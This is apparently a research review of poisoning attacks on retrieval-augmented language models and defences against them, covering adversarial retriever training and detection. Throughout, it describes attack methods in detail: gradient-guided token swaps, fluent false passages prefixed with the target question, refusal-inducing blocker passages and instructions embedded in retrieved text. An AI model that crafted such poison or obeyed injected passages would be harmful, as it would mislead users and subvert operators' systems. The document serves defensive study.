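# Adversarial training and anomaly detection as defences against poisoned knowledge bases in retrieval-augmented language models

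## How can a poisoned knowledge base change a model's answer, and where can a defence act?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using texts that a search component has just fetched, as well as what it learned in training. The texts come from a knowledge base, such as a copy of Wikipedia, a collection of news articles or a company's internal files. Developers use RAG because a model's training data stops at some date and leaves gaps in specialist fields, and because adding a text to a knowledge base costs far less than retraining a model.

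Retrieval also gives anyone who can write to the knowledge base some influence over the answers. In knowledge poisoning, also called corpus poisoning, an attacker inserts or edits texts so that the system retrieves them for certain questions and then answers as the attacker wants. The attacker needs no access to the model or to the user's question. Researchers have tried two broad kinds of defence. Adversarial training trains a model on purpose-made hostile inputs so that it learns to handle them correctly. Anomaly detection scores texts for signs of poisoning and removes those whose score passes a threshold. How much either defence can achieve depends on the route a text takes from the knowledge base to the answer.

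### From question to answer

Before any user asks anything, the operator cuts the source texts into passages, often of a hundred to several hundred words. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each passage into an embedding: a list of numbers, or vector, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question comes in, the same encoder or a companion to it embeds the question. The retriever then compares the question's vector $q$ with the vector $p$ of every passage, commonly by cosine similarity:

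$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Some systems use the plain dot product $q\cdot p$, which also gives a passage a higher score if its vector is longer. The retriever ranks the passages by score and passes on the top $k$, often five. The last component, the generator, is the language model that writes the answer. It receives a fixed instruction, the question and the $k$ passages as a single text.

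A system of this kind uses dense retrieval. The older alternative is keyword retrieval, for which the standard formula is BM25. It scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, giving more weight to words that are rare in the knowledge base. For a question about the capital of Burkina Faso, BM25 favours passages that contain "Burkina". A dense retriever can also find a passage that calls Ouagadougou the country's seat of government, even if the passage shares no words with the question. The two methods therefore have different weaknesses, and an attacker can exploit either.

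### The two conditions

A poisoned passage must rank among the top $k$ passages retrieved for the question and then change the model's answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed paper that set the pattern for most later work, calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

In an invented example, a user asks what year the Marlow Street Bridge opened, and $k$ is 5. The five best clean passages score 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.71 and 0.69. The first two give the correct year, 1931, and the other three discuss the bridge without giving the year. An attacker wants the model to answer 1958.

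| The attacker inserts | Similarity to the question | In the top five? | Years in front of the generator | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A meaningless string tuned to resemble the question | 0.91 | Yes | 1931 twice | 1931 |
| A long article on city transport that mentions 1958 once | 0.63 | No | 1931 twice | 1931 |
| A paragraph on the bridge's opening "in 1958" | 0.85 | Yes | 1958 once, 1931 twice | Uncertain |
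| Five such paragraphs | 0.83 to 0.87 | Yes, all five | 1958 five times | 1958 |

The last row has no clean passages left, so the generator's only evidence for the correct year is what it learned in training.

Zou and colleagues' comparisons also separate the two conditions. They inserted five passages per question and retrieved five. When the inserted passages contained only the question, the retriever returned all of them, but the attacker's answer appeared for only 3% of questions. When the passages contained false text with nothing added to help retrieval, 48% of them reached the top five on one dataset, and the attack succeeded on 69% of questions. On another dataset, such passages reached the top five almost every time, and the attack succeeded on every question. A passage about the right subject is already similar to the question, so it sometimes meets the retrieval condition without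 any added text.

Zou and colleagues' generation condition requires the generator to produce the false answer when the poisoned passage is the only one it receives. An attack can succeed without meeting this condition. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, a preprint, Dahal and Xiong (2026) built test cases in which the wrong answer appears only when the generator combines an inserted passage with a genuine one. This poses a problem for any defence that judges passages one at a time.

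### The main families of attack

The problem in its current form dates from *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023), which describes an attack on the retriever alone. The attack starts with an ordinary passage and swaps its tokens (words or fragments of words) one after another, using the retriever's gradients to choose swaps that bring the passage's vector closer to those of a whole group of questions. This produces a 50-token string of gibberish that the retriever ranks highly. Zhong and colleagues counted a success whenever at least one such string appeared in the top 20 results for a question not used in the optimisation.

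Contriever is a dense retriever trained without labelled pairs of questions and passages. Against it, a single string succeeded on 84.2% of test questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of questions answered from Wikipedia. Retrievers trained on labelled pairs were harder to attack. For one of them, the success rate was 0% with one string and 18.8% with 50. With 500 strings, still less than 0.02% of the knowledge base, the attack succeeded on at least half the questions for every single-vector retriever in the study. The strings also worked on new subjects, and 50 of them optimised on Natural Questions reached the top 20 results for 94.1% of questions in a financial dataset. However, they almost never transferred between retrievers: strings optimised for Contriever succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on a fine-tuned version of it, and no strings transferred between unrelated retrievers.

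None of these figures measures how often the model's answer changed. When Zou and colleagues ran the same attack against a full system, the system gave the attacker's answer to 1% of questions, because gibberish contains no claim for the generator to use in its answer.

Each poisoned passage in PoisonedRAG has one part that gets it retrieved and another, written by a language model, that fluently states the false answer as ordinary fact. In the version that needs no knowledge of the retriever, the first part is an exact copy of the target question. This question prefix became a convention in later experiments, and Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found that it makes the detectors tested on it look better than they are.

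Zou and colleagues tested the attack on 100 questions from each of three datasets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA (whose questions require facts from several passages) and MS MARCO (web search queries). The knowledge bases held between 2.7 and 8.8 million passages. With five poisoned passages per question and Google's PaLM 2 as the generator, the attacker's answer appeared for 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions respectively. Without the attack, the system answered 70%, 80% and 83% correctly. Access to the retriever's parameters made little difference, which is more worrying because it means a crude method was already close to the maximum success rate.

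PaLM 2 and the other generators in that study date from 2023 or earlier, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current models, but newer models are still vulnerable. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) varied seven design choices over 432 configurations, on 100 pairs of matched questions, with two newer open models as generators. A model that answers more readily from its context also does so when that context is poisoned. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b declined to answer less often than Meta's Llama 4 Scout and gave the attacker's answer about 17 percentage points more often.

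How well keyword search resists poisoning depends on how the poison is written. Zhong and colleagues' attack had a 0% success rate against BM25, but Pereira and colleagues found BM25 the most exposed of the three retrievers they compared. The first attack used optimised gibberish, which shares few words with any question. Pereira and colleagues' passages open with the question and repeat its key terms, so BM25 ranks them highly. Compared with BM25, dense retrieval lowered the chance that one of these passages reached the top $k$ by only about 4 percentage points, against 17 for a retriever that follows links between related texts. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that mixing BM25 with dense search blocked every gradient-guided attack in its tests. That makes sense for poison tuned to one kind of score, but fluent text that repeats the question does well on both.

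Five poisoned passages per question is a conspicuous number, and later attacks work with one. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) and *One Shot Dominance*, by Chang, Li and colleagues, both set this limit. The poisoned passage then shares the context with four clean ones that may contradict it, so it has to be the most persuasive of the five. Kumar and Sahaym describe such passages as framed as corrections backed by newer data, or as carrying dates and signs of authority, and genuine updates to a knowledge base look much the same.

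Another family of attacks puts an instruction in a passage that should supply evidence. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) calls this indirect prompt injection, in which the generator follows a command inside a retrieved passage as if the user or operator had given it. In Zou and colleagues' comparison, embedded instructions succeeded on 62% of Natural Questions items and 93% of HotpotQA items. Their drawback for the attacker is that they look like instructions.

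Some attackers try to stop the system from answering. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2025), in *Machine Against the RAG*, describe "blocker" passages, which lead the system to refuse a question it could otherwise have answered. Variants of this attack work only when a question contains a chosen trigger, such as the name of a company. A detector that looks for false claims is unlikely to catch a passage whose only effect is a refusal.

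### What the attacker knows and can write

Poisoning experiments depend on a threat model, the set of assumptions about the attacker. In Zou and colleagues' threat model, the attacker chooses the target questions in advance and can add a few passages for each, but cannot read the rest of the knowledge base or access the generator. They consider two levels of access to the retriever. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic if the operator has downloaded a public model. In the black-box setting, the attacker can neither inspect the retriever nor send it queries.

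Every attack requires write access to the knowledge base, which is often easy to get. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could plant edits in 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and note that anyone can publish a website for a crawler to collect. Poisoning a private knowledge base requires an insider or some route by which outside text enters it.

Knowing the question in advance is a strong assumption, because users phrase things in their own way. To test the effect of rewording, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase each target question before retrieval, and the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%. Other attacks, such as Zhong and colleagues', do not need a fixed question. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 135 studies and found that 31 of 64 attack papers study attacks on questions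 or records that the attacker does not know beforehand, while only 2 of 56 defence papers address that case.

Most of these experiments test a defence against attacks designed without knowledge of it. Kumar and Sahaym assume a stronger attacker, who knows the detector's algorithm and thresholds and can query the system to learn whether a passage got through. An attacker who uses this knowledge to craft poisoned passages is called adaptive. A defence that works only while it stays secret offers weak protection. Attackers who tamper with the retriever's training pose a separate problem, because every passage in the knowledge base may look normal.

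### How researchers measure attacks and defences

An attack is usually measured by its attack success rate, the share of attacked questions on which the attacker gets the intended result. Researchers define that result differently. Zhong and colleagues count a hostile passage in the top 20 retrieved, while Zou and colleagues count an answer that contains the attacker's answer as a string of characters. Zou and colleagues checked their rule by hand and found it close to human judgement. The rule gave a success rate of 97% with both PaLM 2 and GPT-4, and human judgement gave 98% and 92%.

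String matching wrongly counts an attack as successful when the model mentions the false answer only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong used both string matching and a language model as judge to score the same answers to 100 HotpotQA questions, with one poisoned passage per question and no defence. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 responses, but the judge classed only 35 as endorsing it and nine more as unclear. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model as judge, in a benchmark of 13 attacks and 7 defences. Success rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same definition of success. The definition matters most when a defence makes the model more likely to discuss doubtful evidence in its answer.

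Detectors need other measures. Suppose a detector gives each passage a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and removes those above a threshold. Four poisoned passages score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five clean ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The miss rate is the share of poisoned passages the detector lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean passages it removes.

| Threshold | Poisoned passages let through | Miss rate | Clean passages removed | False-positive rate |
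|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.55 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0 of 4 | 0% | 3 of 5 | 60% |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned passage scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Here the poisoned passage scores higher in 5 + 5 + 4 + 2 = 16 of the 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The AUROC is 0.80 in every row of the table, including the first, where the detector catches nothing. A good AUROC shows that a useful threshold may exist, but not that the operator has found it.

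The harm from false positives depends on where the detector runs. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate that screens five clean passages per question will remove at least one of them on about 5% of questions, if its errors are independent. The same detector would delete about 27,000 clean passages if it ran once over the whole Natural Questions knowledge base.

### Where a defence can act

Some defences need neither training nor detection. Rewording the question helps only slightly, as the figures above show. Deleting exact duplicates did nothing against PoisonedRAG, whose passages all differ. Retrieving more passages dilutes the poison once every poisoned passage is already in the context, but Zou and colleagues still measured an attack success rate of 41% in a black-box test with 50 passages retrieved, five of them poisoned. If a poisoned passage ranks just below the cut-off, increasing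 the number of passages retrieved, $k$, can bring it into the context, as Pereira and colleagues found when they raised $k$ from 2 to 5.

Training the retriever targets the retrieval condition. The defender adjusts the encoder so that manipulated passages score lower, fall out of the top $k$ and never reach the generator. This works best on passages that rank highly because of a quirk of the encoder, as Zhong and colleagues' strings do. A fluent false paragraph about the right subject is harder to demote because it is relevant to the question. If the passage encoder changes, the operator must also embed the whole knowledge base again. Some defences strengthen retrieval without training. *ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) slightly perturbs each pairing of question and passage and demotes passages whose match proves unstable. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) describes averaging the embeddings of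 a passage's fragments, so that a poisoned fragment counts for less.

Training the generator targets the generation condition and does not change retrieval. The defender trains the model on questions accompanied by misleading passages and rewards correct answers, in the hope that it learns to weigh conflicting evidence or fall back on its own knowledge. Only operators who can fine-tune the model can use this defence, which rules out many systems built on a commercial provider's model.

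A detector can screen the retrieved passages and remove suspicious ones before the generator runs. It can check each passage for odd wording or an unusually close match to the question, or compare the passages to find several that are too similar to each other or that contradict the rest. An operator could also screen texts as they enter the knowledge base, but few researchers have worked on that. Xu and colleagues count 42 papers whose attack begins with poison planted before retrieval and 4 whose defence acts mainly at that stage. According to the same survey, the main difficulty for detectors at any stage is that many rely on poison looking abnormal, while attackers have moved towards text that fits its surroundings.

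The last point at which a defence can act is while the model generates its answer. *RevPRAG* (2024) looks for poisoning in the generator's activations, the internal values it computes as it produces text. Other designs have the generator answer from each passage separately and then combine the answers, so that a poisoned passage can affect only one of them. Inspecting activations requires access to the model's internals, and answering passage by passage multiplies the computation. If a defence only detects poisoning at this stage, the system can withhold the wrong answer, but it must still find the right one from passages that may be poisoned.

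## How is a retriever trained against manipulated passages, and how much harder does it become to fool?

A retriever learns from questions paired with relevant and irrelevant passages. Ordinary training uses those passages as they stand. In adversarial training, a program also alters the passages as an attacker might, and the retriever learns from the altered versions as well. Researchers usually write the goal as a minimisation over a maximisation:

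$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(q,P)}\Big[\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\;L\big(\theta;\,q,\,a(P)\big)\Big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the retriever's weights, $q$ for a question and $P$ for the passages that accompany it in training. The loss $L$ is high when the retriever ranks those passages badly. The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains every alteration $a$ that the imagined attacker may make. The inner maximisation looks for the alteration that does the most damage to the current retriever, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that this alteration does little damage on average.

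Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for text. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about three million ways to replace one token in a 100-token passage and more than four trillion ways to replace two. Practical methods therefore approximate the solution, often by taking a single step in a direction that increases the loss. The choice of $\mathcal{A}$ also limits what the retriever learns, because the loss excludes alterations outside that set.

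Retrieval researchers first used adversarial training to improve results on ordinary questions, and later to resist attacks. Lupart and Clinchant (2023) pursued the first aim in *A Study on FGSM Adversarial Training for Neural Retrieval*. They used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every input number by a small fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss.

### The ordinary loss and the added penalties

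Most dense retrievers learn from a contrastive loss, which is low when the relevant passage scores well above the irrelevant ones. With one relevant passage $p^+$ and seven irrelevant passages $p^-_1,\dots,p^-_7$, the loss is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,p^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,p^+)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{7}e^{s(q,p^-_j)/\tau}}$$

where $s$ is the similarity score and $\tau$, the temperature, controls how much small differences in score matter. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.01, the relevant passage scores 0.80, the closest irrelevant passage scores 0.78 and the other six score 0.70. The loss is about 0.13. If an attacker's edits lift the closest irrelevant passage from 0.78 to 0.82, the loss jumps to about 2.13. The ordinary loss already reacts strongly to a manipulated passage, provided the training data contain one.

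The preprint *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compares several ways of supplying such passages. All start from the contrastive loss above, with the same seven irrelevant passages and the same temperature.

Three of their methods make one small alteration to each passage:

- Character and word edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
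- HotFlip, the gradient-guided search behind Zhong and colleagues' attack, replaces a token with one that the retriever's gradients predict will raise the score.
- Sentence injection adds an unrelated sentence, such as an advertisement.

None of these changes makes a passage more relevant, so the altered passage $p'$ should not outscore the original $p$. Tamber and colleagues enforce this with a squared hinge penalty, added to the contrastive loss with a weight $w$:

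$$w\cdot\max\big(0,\;s(q,p')-s(q,p)\big)^2$$

If the clean passage scores 0.70 and the edited one 0.78, the rise is 0.08 and the penalty before weighting is 0.0064. A rise of 0.04 gives a quarter of that penalty, 0.0016, and an edit that lowers the score gives none. A single edit usually moves a cosine score by much less than these amounts, which probably explains the very large weights used for the retriever. At medium strength, the weight for character and word edits was 65,536, so a rise of only 0.002 adds about 0.26 to the loss.

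Passages injected with the question itself need a different rule. Real FAQ pages also repeat the question, so penalising all repetition could harm ordinary retrieval. Training therefore inserts the question only into irrelevant passages, and the penalty applies only when an injected passage outscores the relevant one. If the relevant passage scores 0.80, an injected passage scoring 0.86 adds a penalty of 0.0036 before weighting, and one scoring 0.75 adds none.

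Projected gradient descent, or PGD, leaves the words alone. It perturbs the token embeddings, the vectors into which the encoder first converts each token. Training begins with a random perturbation $\delta_0$ no longer than a limit $\epsilon$, takes one step of size $\eta$ that raises the loss, and shortens the result if it has passed the limit:

$$\delta_1=\Pi_{\epsilon}\big(\delta_0+\eta\,\nabla_{\delta}L\big)$$

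Training then minimises the sum of the clean loss and the loss under $\delta_1$. The perturbed vectors need not match any real word, so PGD can train the retriever on changes that no attacker could type. The hope is that a retriever that tolerates these changes will also tolerate real edits.

For paraphrase training, a language model rewords each passage, and the squared difference between the scores of the original and reworded passages is added to the training loss. The combined method applies PGD to every token and, to save computation, gives each passage only one other alteration, chosen at random from character and word edits, HotFlip and injection. Tamber and colleagues left paraphrasing out of the combination because it gave little protection on its own.

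### Results for the retriever

The retriever in these experiments was E5, a 110-million-parameter model built on Google's BERT. Tamber and colleagues trained it on four question-answering and fact-checking datasets, including Natural Questions and HotpotQA. They tested its resistance to manipulated passages on 97 web search questions from TREC-DL19 and TREC-DL20, for which human assessors graded passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3. The retriever searched the full MS MARCO collection of 8.8 million passages.

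The editing attacks started with three grade-0 passages per question and changed each one until it ranked first. A search kept the 16 best versions of the passage, tried 16 new variants of each, and repeated this for up to 512 steps. The search ran against whichever retriever was under test, so the attacks on the hardened models were tailored to them. One of the three editing attacks, masked-model swaps, was not used in training. It uses a separate language model to propose replacements that fit the surrounding words, which leaves the text fairly readable.

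The injection tests use other definitions of success. Sentence injection succeeds if inserting an unrelated sentence into a grade-3 passage raises its score at all. Question injection succeeds if a grade-0 passage with the question inserted ranks first. The table gives the results at medium training strength. Retrieval quality is measured by nDCG@10, a score out of 100 for how well the top ten results are ordered, averaged over 12 test sets.

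| Training | Steps: character and word edits | Steps: HotFlip | Steps: masked-model swaps | Sentence injection succeeds | Question injection succeeds | Retrieval quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 16.2 | 33.9 | 31.2% | 4.31% | 57.0 |
| Character and word edits | 161 | 20.3 | 38.5 | 29.5% | 3.48% | 57.4 |
| HotFlip | 66.4 | 18.4 | 35.2 | 30.2% | 3.74% | 56.8 |
| PGD | 80.2 | 17.4 | 36.2 | 28.2% | 3.99% | 58.1 |
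| Injection | 63.8 | 16.0 | 33.9 | 10.2% | 1.70% | 57.0 |
| Paraphrase | 62.0 | 16.1 | 34.1 | 29.6% | 3.88% | 57.3 |
| Combined | 163 | 24.2 | 44.0 | 10.4% | 1.28% | 57.7 |

Combined training raised the average number of steps that character and word edits needed to move a passage to first place from 62.7 to 163, counting each failed attack as 512 steps. Excluding failures, the average rose from about 61 to about 139. The edits still moved 93.5% of passages to first place within 512 steps, down from 99.7%. HotFlip and masked-model swaps succeeded on every passage both before and after combined training.

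Training on HotFlip swaps was a poor defence against HotFlip. It added about two steps to the attack, while training on crude character and word edits added four. This may be because each training example contains only one swap, whereas the attack makes many in sequence, choosing each according to how the retriever responds after the previous one.

Average retrieval quality rose slightly under most of the methods. With combined training it improved on eight of the 12 test sets and fell on four, and one set of climate claims accounted for almost half of the net gain. The tables give one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated training runs, so a gain of 0.7 points is best read as no visible loss. At the highest PGD strength, the average was 57.3, still above the untrained figure, even though quality on Natural Questions had dropped from 51.6 to 42.5.

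### Edits and injections need separate training

Tamber and colleagues trained each variant at three strengths and used Spearman's rank correlation to test whether resistance to each attack rose with training strength. The correlation is 1 when resistance always rises with strength and 0 when there is no consistent trend. The table shows their figures for the retriever, with the signs of the injection rows reversed so that a positive number always means resistance tended to rise with training strength.

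| Attack | Trained on character and word edits | Trained on HotFlip | Trained with PGD | Trained on injection | Trained on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character and word edits | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| HotFlip | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Masked-model swaps | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Sentence injection | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Question injection | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.10 |

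A rank correlation measures how consistent a trend is, not its size. The correlation of 0.87 for HotFlip attacks on a retriever trained on character and word edits corresponds to a rise from 16.2 to 24.3 steps at the highest strength. The correlation of 0.58 for PGD against sentence injection corresponds to a fall from 31.2% to 27.0%.

Even so, training on one kind of edit generally helps against the others in the table but has little effect on injected text. Injection training cuts sentence injection to 4.5% at its highest strength, but character and word edits then take 65.5 steps, compared with 62.7 without adversarial training. The two kinds of attack seem to exploit different weaknesses. Editing attacks make many changes that should not matter, each of which raises the passage's score slightly. Sentence injection works when the retriever fails to lower a passage's score for containing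 foreign material, and question injection works when it gives too much credit for repeated wording.

Only the combined method did well on both attacks, because its training included both. In practice, this is a problem because a defender has to list the attacks in advance.

Question injection is the test closest to PoisonedRAG's question prefix. Combined training reduced its success from 4.31% to 1.28%. But the injected passages were off topic and had to rank first out of 8.8 million, whereas PoisonedRAG's passages are on topic and only have to reach the top five. The low success rates are therefore little evidence of how well this training would work against PoisonedRAG. The loss also has no term to lower the ranking of relevant but false passages, and teaching a system to reject those requires other training data.

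### Rerankers gain more than retrievers

Many search systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each of the retriever's top candidates and then reorders the candidates. Tamber and colleagues applied the same training methods to a 600-million-parameter reranker built on Alibaba's Qwen3. The methods worked better on the reranker than on the retriever.

Combined training raised the average number of HotFlip steps from 61.8 to 151 and lowered the attack's success rate from 97.9% to 94.5%. It cut the success rate of sentence injection from 21.1% to 0.32% and that of question injection from 3.08% to 0.03%. High-strength training on character and word edits alone cut the success rate of such edits from 94.2% to 30.2%, the largest fall for any editing attack on either model. Masked-model swaps still succeeded on 88.7% of passages against the same reranker.

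The separation between edits and injections was sharper for the reranker. Injection training made it slightly easier to attack with HotFlip, which needed 52.4 steps instead of 61.8, and training on character and word edits made it slightly more vulnerable to sentence injection. This separation may not hold for every kind of model. For reward models, which score a chatbot's answers while it is being trained, injection training also made attacks with character and word edits harder, raising the steps needed from 97.9 to 163.

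The reranker may have an advantage because it can check each part of a passage against the question, while a retriever must compress the passage into one vector before any question arrives. Other differences could also explain the result, because the reranker was a larger and newer model and an edited passage had to beat only about 100 candidates. An operator who already runs a reranker can harden it without embedding the knowledge base again, since it stores no passage vectors.

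### What extra steps are worth to a defender

Tamber and colleagues attribute the high attack success rates, including HotFlip's 100% against the defended retriever, to the large budget they gave the attacker. They argue that smaller budgets make models look safer than they are. To show this, they attacked the retriever with character and word edits under two budgets, before and after high-strength training on such edits.

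| Attack budget | Success with no adversarial training | Success after high-strength training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 versions kept, 8 variants of each, 128 steps | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| 16 versions kept, 16 variants of each, 512 steps | 99.7% | 78.0% |

Training appears to have almost solved the problem when the search budget is small, but a longer search fools the same model with more than three-quarters of the passages. Counting the steps an attack needs under a large budget is a sound way to compare models. Published success rates mean little unless the budget is also reported.

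Each attack step scores 256 candidate texts, so combined training raises the number of texts scored from about 16,000 to about 42,000 for a character-and-word attack, and from about 4,100 to about 6,200 for HotFlip. The increase matters if the attacker has to send each candidate to the live system, where the operator can limit the number of requests. An attacker who has a copy of the retriever, which HotFlip requires, needs only more computing time.

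Running HotFlip at this scale takes little computing time. Tamber and colleagues ran it on 300 texts against a 3-billion-parameter reward model in roughly 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or about five minutes per text. Their retriever is less than a twentieth the size of that model.

Extra edits might also leave more traces for a detector to find. In one example, 407 character and word edits make a passage about trees rank first for a question about whether caffeine is a narcotic, but they turn its second half into a long run of misspelt fragments. Swaps suggested by a masked language model achieve the same ranking in 113 steps and leave odd but readable sentences about coffee and rats. Both attacks leave the first half of the passage unchanged, so an attacker could put a false claim there.

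The step counts probably overstate how much work a poisoner would need to do. The tests started with irrelevant passages and required them to rank first. A poisoner would start with a paragraph on the right subject and would need it to rank only fifth or higher. Zou and colleagues found that such paragraphs often rank that high without further changes.

### Training on complete adversarial passages

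The methods so far train the retriever on passages with one alteration, although a real attack makes dozens. Training on passages from finished attacks would match the threat better, but they are slow to produce. The peer-reviewed paper *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Lupart and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster way to make them.

Their method works on vectors and converts the result back to text at the end. A reconstruction model first learns to recover a passage's tokens from the retriever's token-level embeddings, which it does with about 99% accuracy. For each target passage, a small network then changes those embeddings under two opposing pressures:

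$$L_{\text{attack}}=L_{\text{MSE}}-\min(L_{\text{CE}},\,\lambda)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the old and new embeddings. Minimising it keeps the passage's embedding nearly the same, so the passage ranks for the same questions. The second term grows as the recovered words differ more from the original ones, up to a cap $\lambda$ of 5. The result is a largely meaningless passage that the retriever treats much like the real one, and the attacker does not need to know any questions to create it.

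Against SimLM, a BERT-based retriever, this took about 120 seconds per passage on TREC-DL19, compared with 512 seconds for an accelerated HotFlip. The output is also much closer to normal text as measured by perplexity, which simple filters use and which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. Its perplexity averaged 189, compared with 6,033 for HotFlip.

Li, Lupart and colleagues made one adversarial passage for each of 7,000 question-passage pairs from MS MARCO, then fine-tuned the SimLM retriever with these passages as examples of irrelevant results. At two minutes per passage, producing them one after another would take almost ten days, and HotFlip would take about six weeks.

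The attack's success rate fell by an average of 7.9% in relative terms across six datasets. A cut of that size would lower the 98.4% success rate on TREC-DL19 to about 91%. Retrieval quality rose by only 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li, Lupart and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and they tested the retriever only against the attack used in its training. They do not say whether they generated new passages against the fine-tuned model. If they reused the old ones, an attacker who generated new ones would probably do better. Generating passages with little compute removes one obstacle to this kind of training, but so far the gain in resistance is small.

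### More data, larger models and the cost in accuracy

In *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025), which is also peer-reviewed, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues asked whether resistance improves predictably as models and datasets grow. They trained BERT retrievers of 0.5 million to 87 million parameters on 30,000 to 480,000 question-passage pairs. The attack replaces important words in an existing passage with synonyms to move it up the ranking. The study therefore covers training against manipulated passages, but not against inserted passages that make false claims.

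With ordinary training, resistance to this attack rose and fell irregularly as the models grew. Adversarial training raised it at every size and made the trend smooth. For $n$ training pairs, the loss on attacked rankings followed

$$L(n)=\left(\frac{2{,}810}{n}\right)^{0.80}+0.07$$

Each doubling of the data reduces the first term by about 43%. The 0.07 term stays the same however much data the operator adds. Liu and colleagues also fitted a similar curve for model size, which has a floor of 0.22 and fits less closely.

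Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training gave the best resistance of the four training methods they compared but did poorly on ordinary retrieval, which conflicts with Tamber and colleagues' result on accuracy. The most likely explanation is that Liu and colleagues held the total amount of data constant, so adversarial examples replaced a quarter or half of the normal ones, while Tamber and colleagues kept all the normal examples and added penalties. The two studies also used different attacks and different measures of quality. Together they suggest that an operator can avoid the loss of accuracy by using more computation and carefully tuning the strength of the adversarial training.

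Liu and colleagues also propose adjusting the balance between the two goals during training. The total loss is $\omega\ell_R+(1-\omega)\ell_E$, where $\ell_R$ measures errors on attacked examples and $\ell_E$ errors on normal ones. The weight $\omega$ changes at each step according to the ratio of the two losses. They estimate that this increased the gain from using a larger model by up to 2.5 times under a fixed budget. They also estimate that a 10% improvement in both goals over a leading 7-billion-parameter retriever would take 175 billion parameters and ten times the training data. That second estimate deserves little confidence, because 175 billion parameters is about 2,000 times the size of the largest model used to derive it.

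### Retrievers built on large language models

Many of the best current retrievers are adapted from large language models with billions of parameters, but most of the training experiments above used much smaller models. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) measured how well these larger retrievers resist poisoning as released, but did not train any of them against it. Their paper, *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, is a manuscript submitted to a journal.

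They used Zhong and colleagues' attack, with full access to each retriever and the same test of success: at least one adversarial string in the top 20 results for a new question. These are the success rates with 50 strings in a knowledge base of millions of passages, averaged over five runs:

| Retriever | Type | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | BERT-style, 110 million parameters | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
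| BGE-M3 | BERT-style, 561 million | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | Language model, 7 billion | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| DIVER | Language model, 4 billion | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| ReasonEmbed | Language model, 8 billion | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3 | Language model, 8 billion | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | Language model, 8 billion | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | Language model, 7 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

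Comparing the newer models with Contriever overstates their advantage, because some of the gap between old and new retrievers comes from the scoring formula. Contriever ranks by dot product, so an attacker can gain by making a passage's vector longer. All the other retrievers in the table use cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. BGE-M3 has the older architecture but uses cosine similarity, and it does about as well as DIVER on Natural Questions. An operator can check which formula a retriever uses before considering any adversarial training.

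Qwen3's 5.2% is compatible with the 100% that HotFlip achieved against the hardened E5 because the attackers faced different tasks. Li and colleagues required a few strings to work on thousands of questions the attacker had not seen. In the E5 experiments, the attacker knew the question and made a passage for it alone, which is far easier. Targeted poisoning like PoisonedRAG falls into the easier category. It also uses fluent text on the right subject, whereas Li and colleagues' strings are gibberish, often in several scripts at once.

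The researchers also inserted the strings made for each retriever into the knowledge bases of the seven others. Every success rate was below 1%, even with Contriever as the target. The method therefore rarely works for an attacker who does not know which retriever a system uses. But the weights of all eight are public, so an attacker who guesses the right retriever has full access to it.

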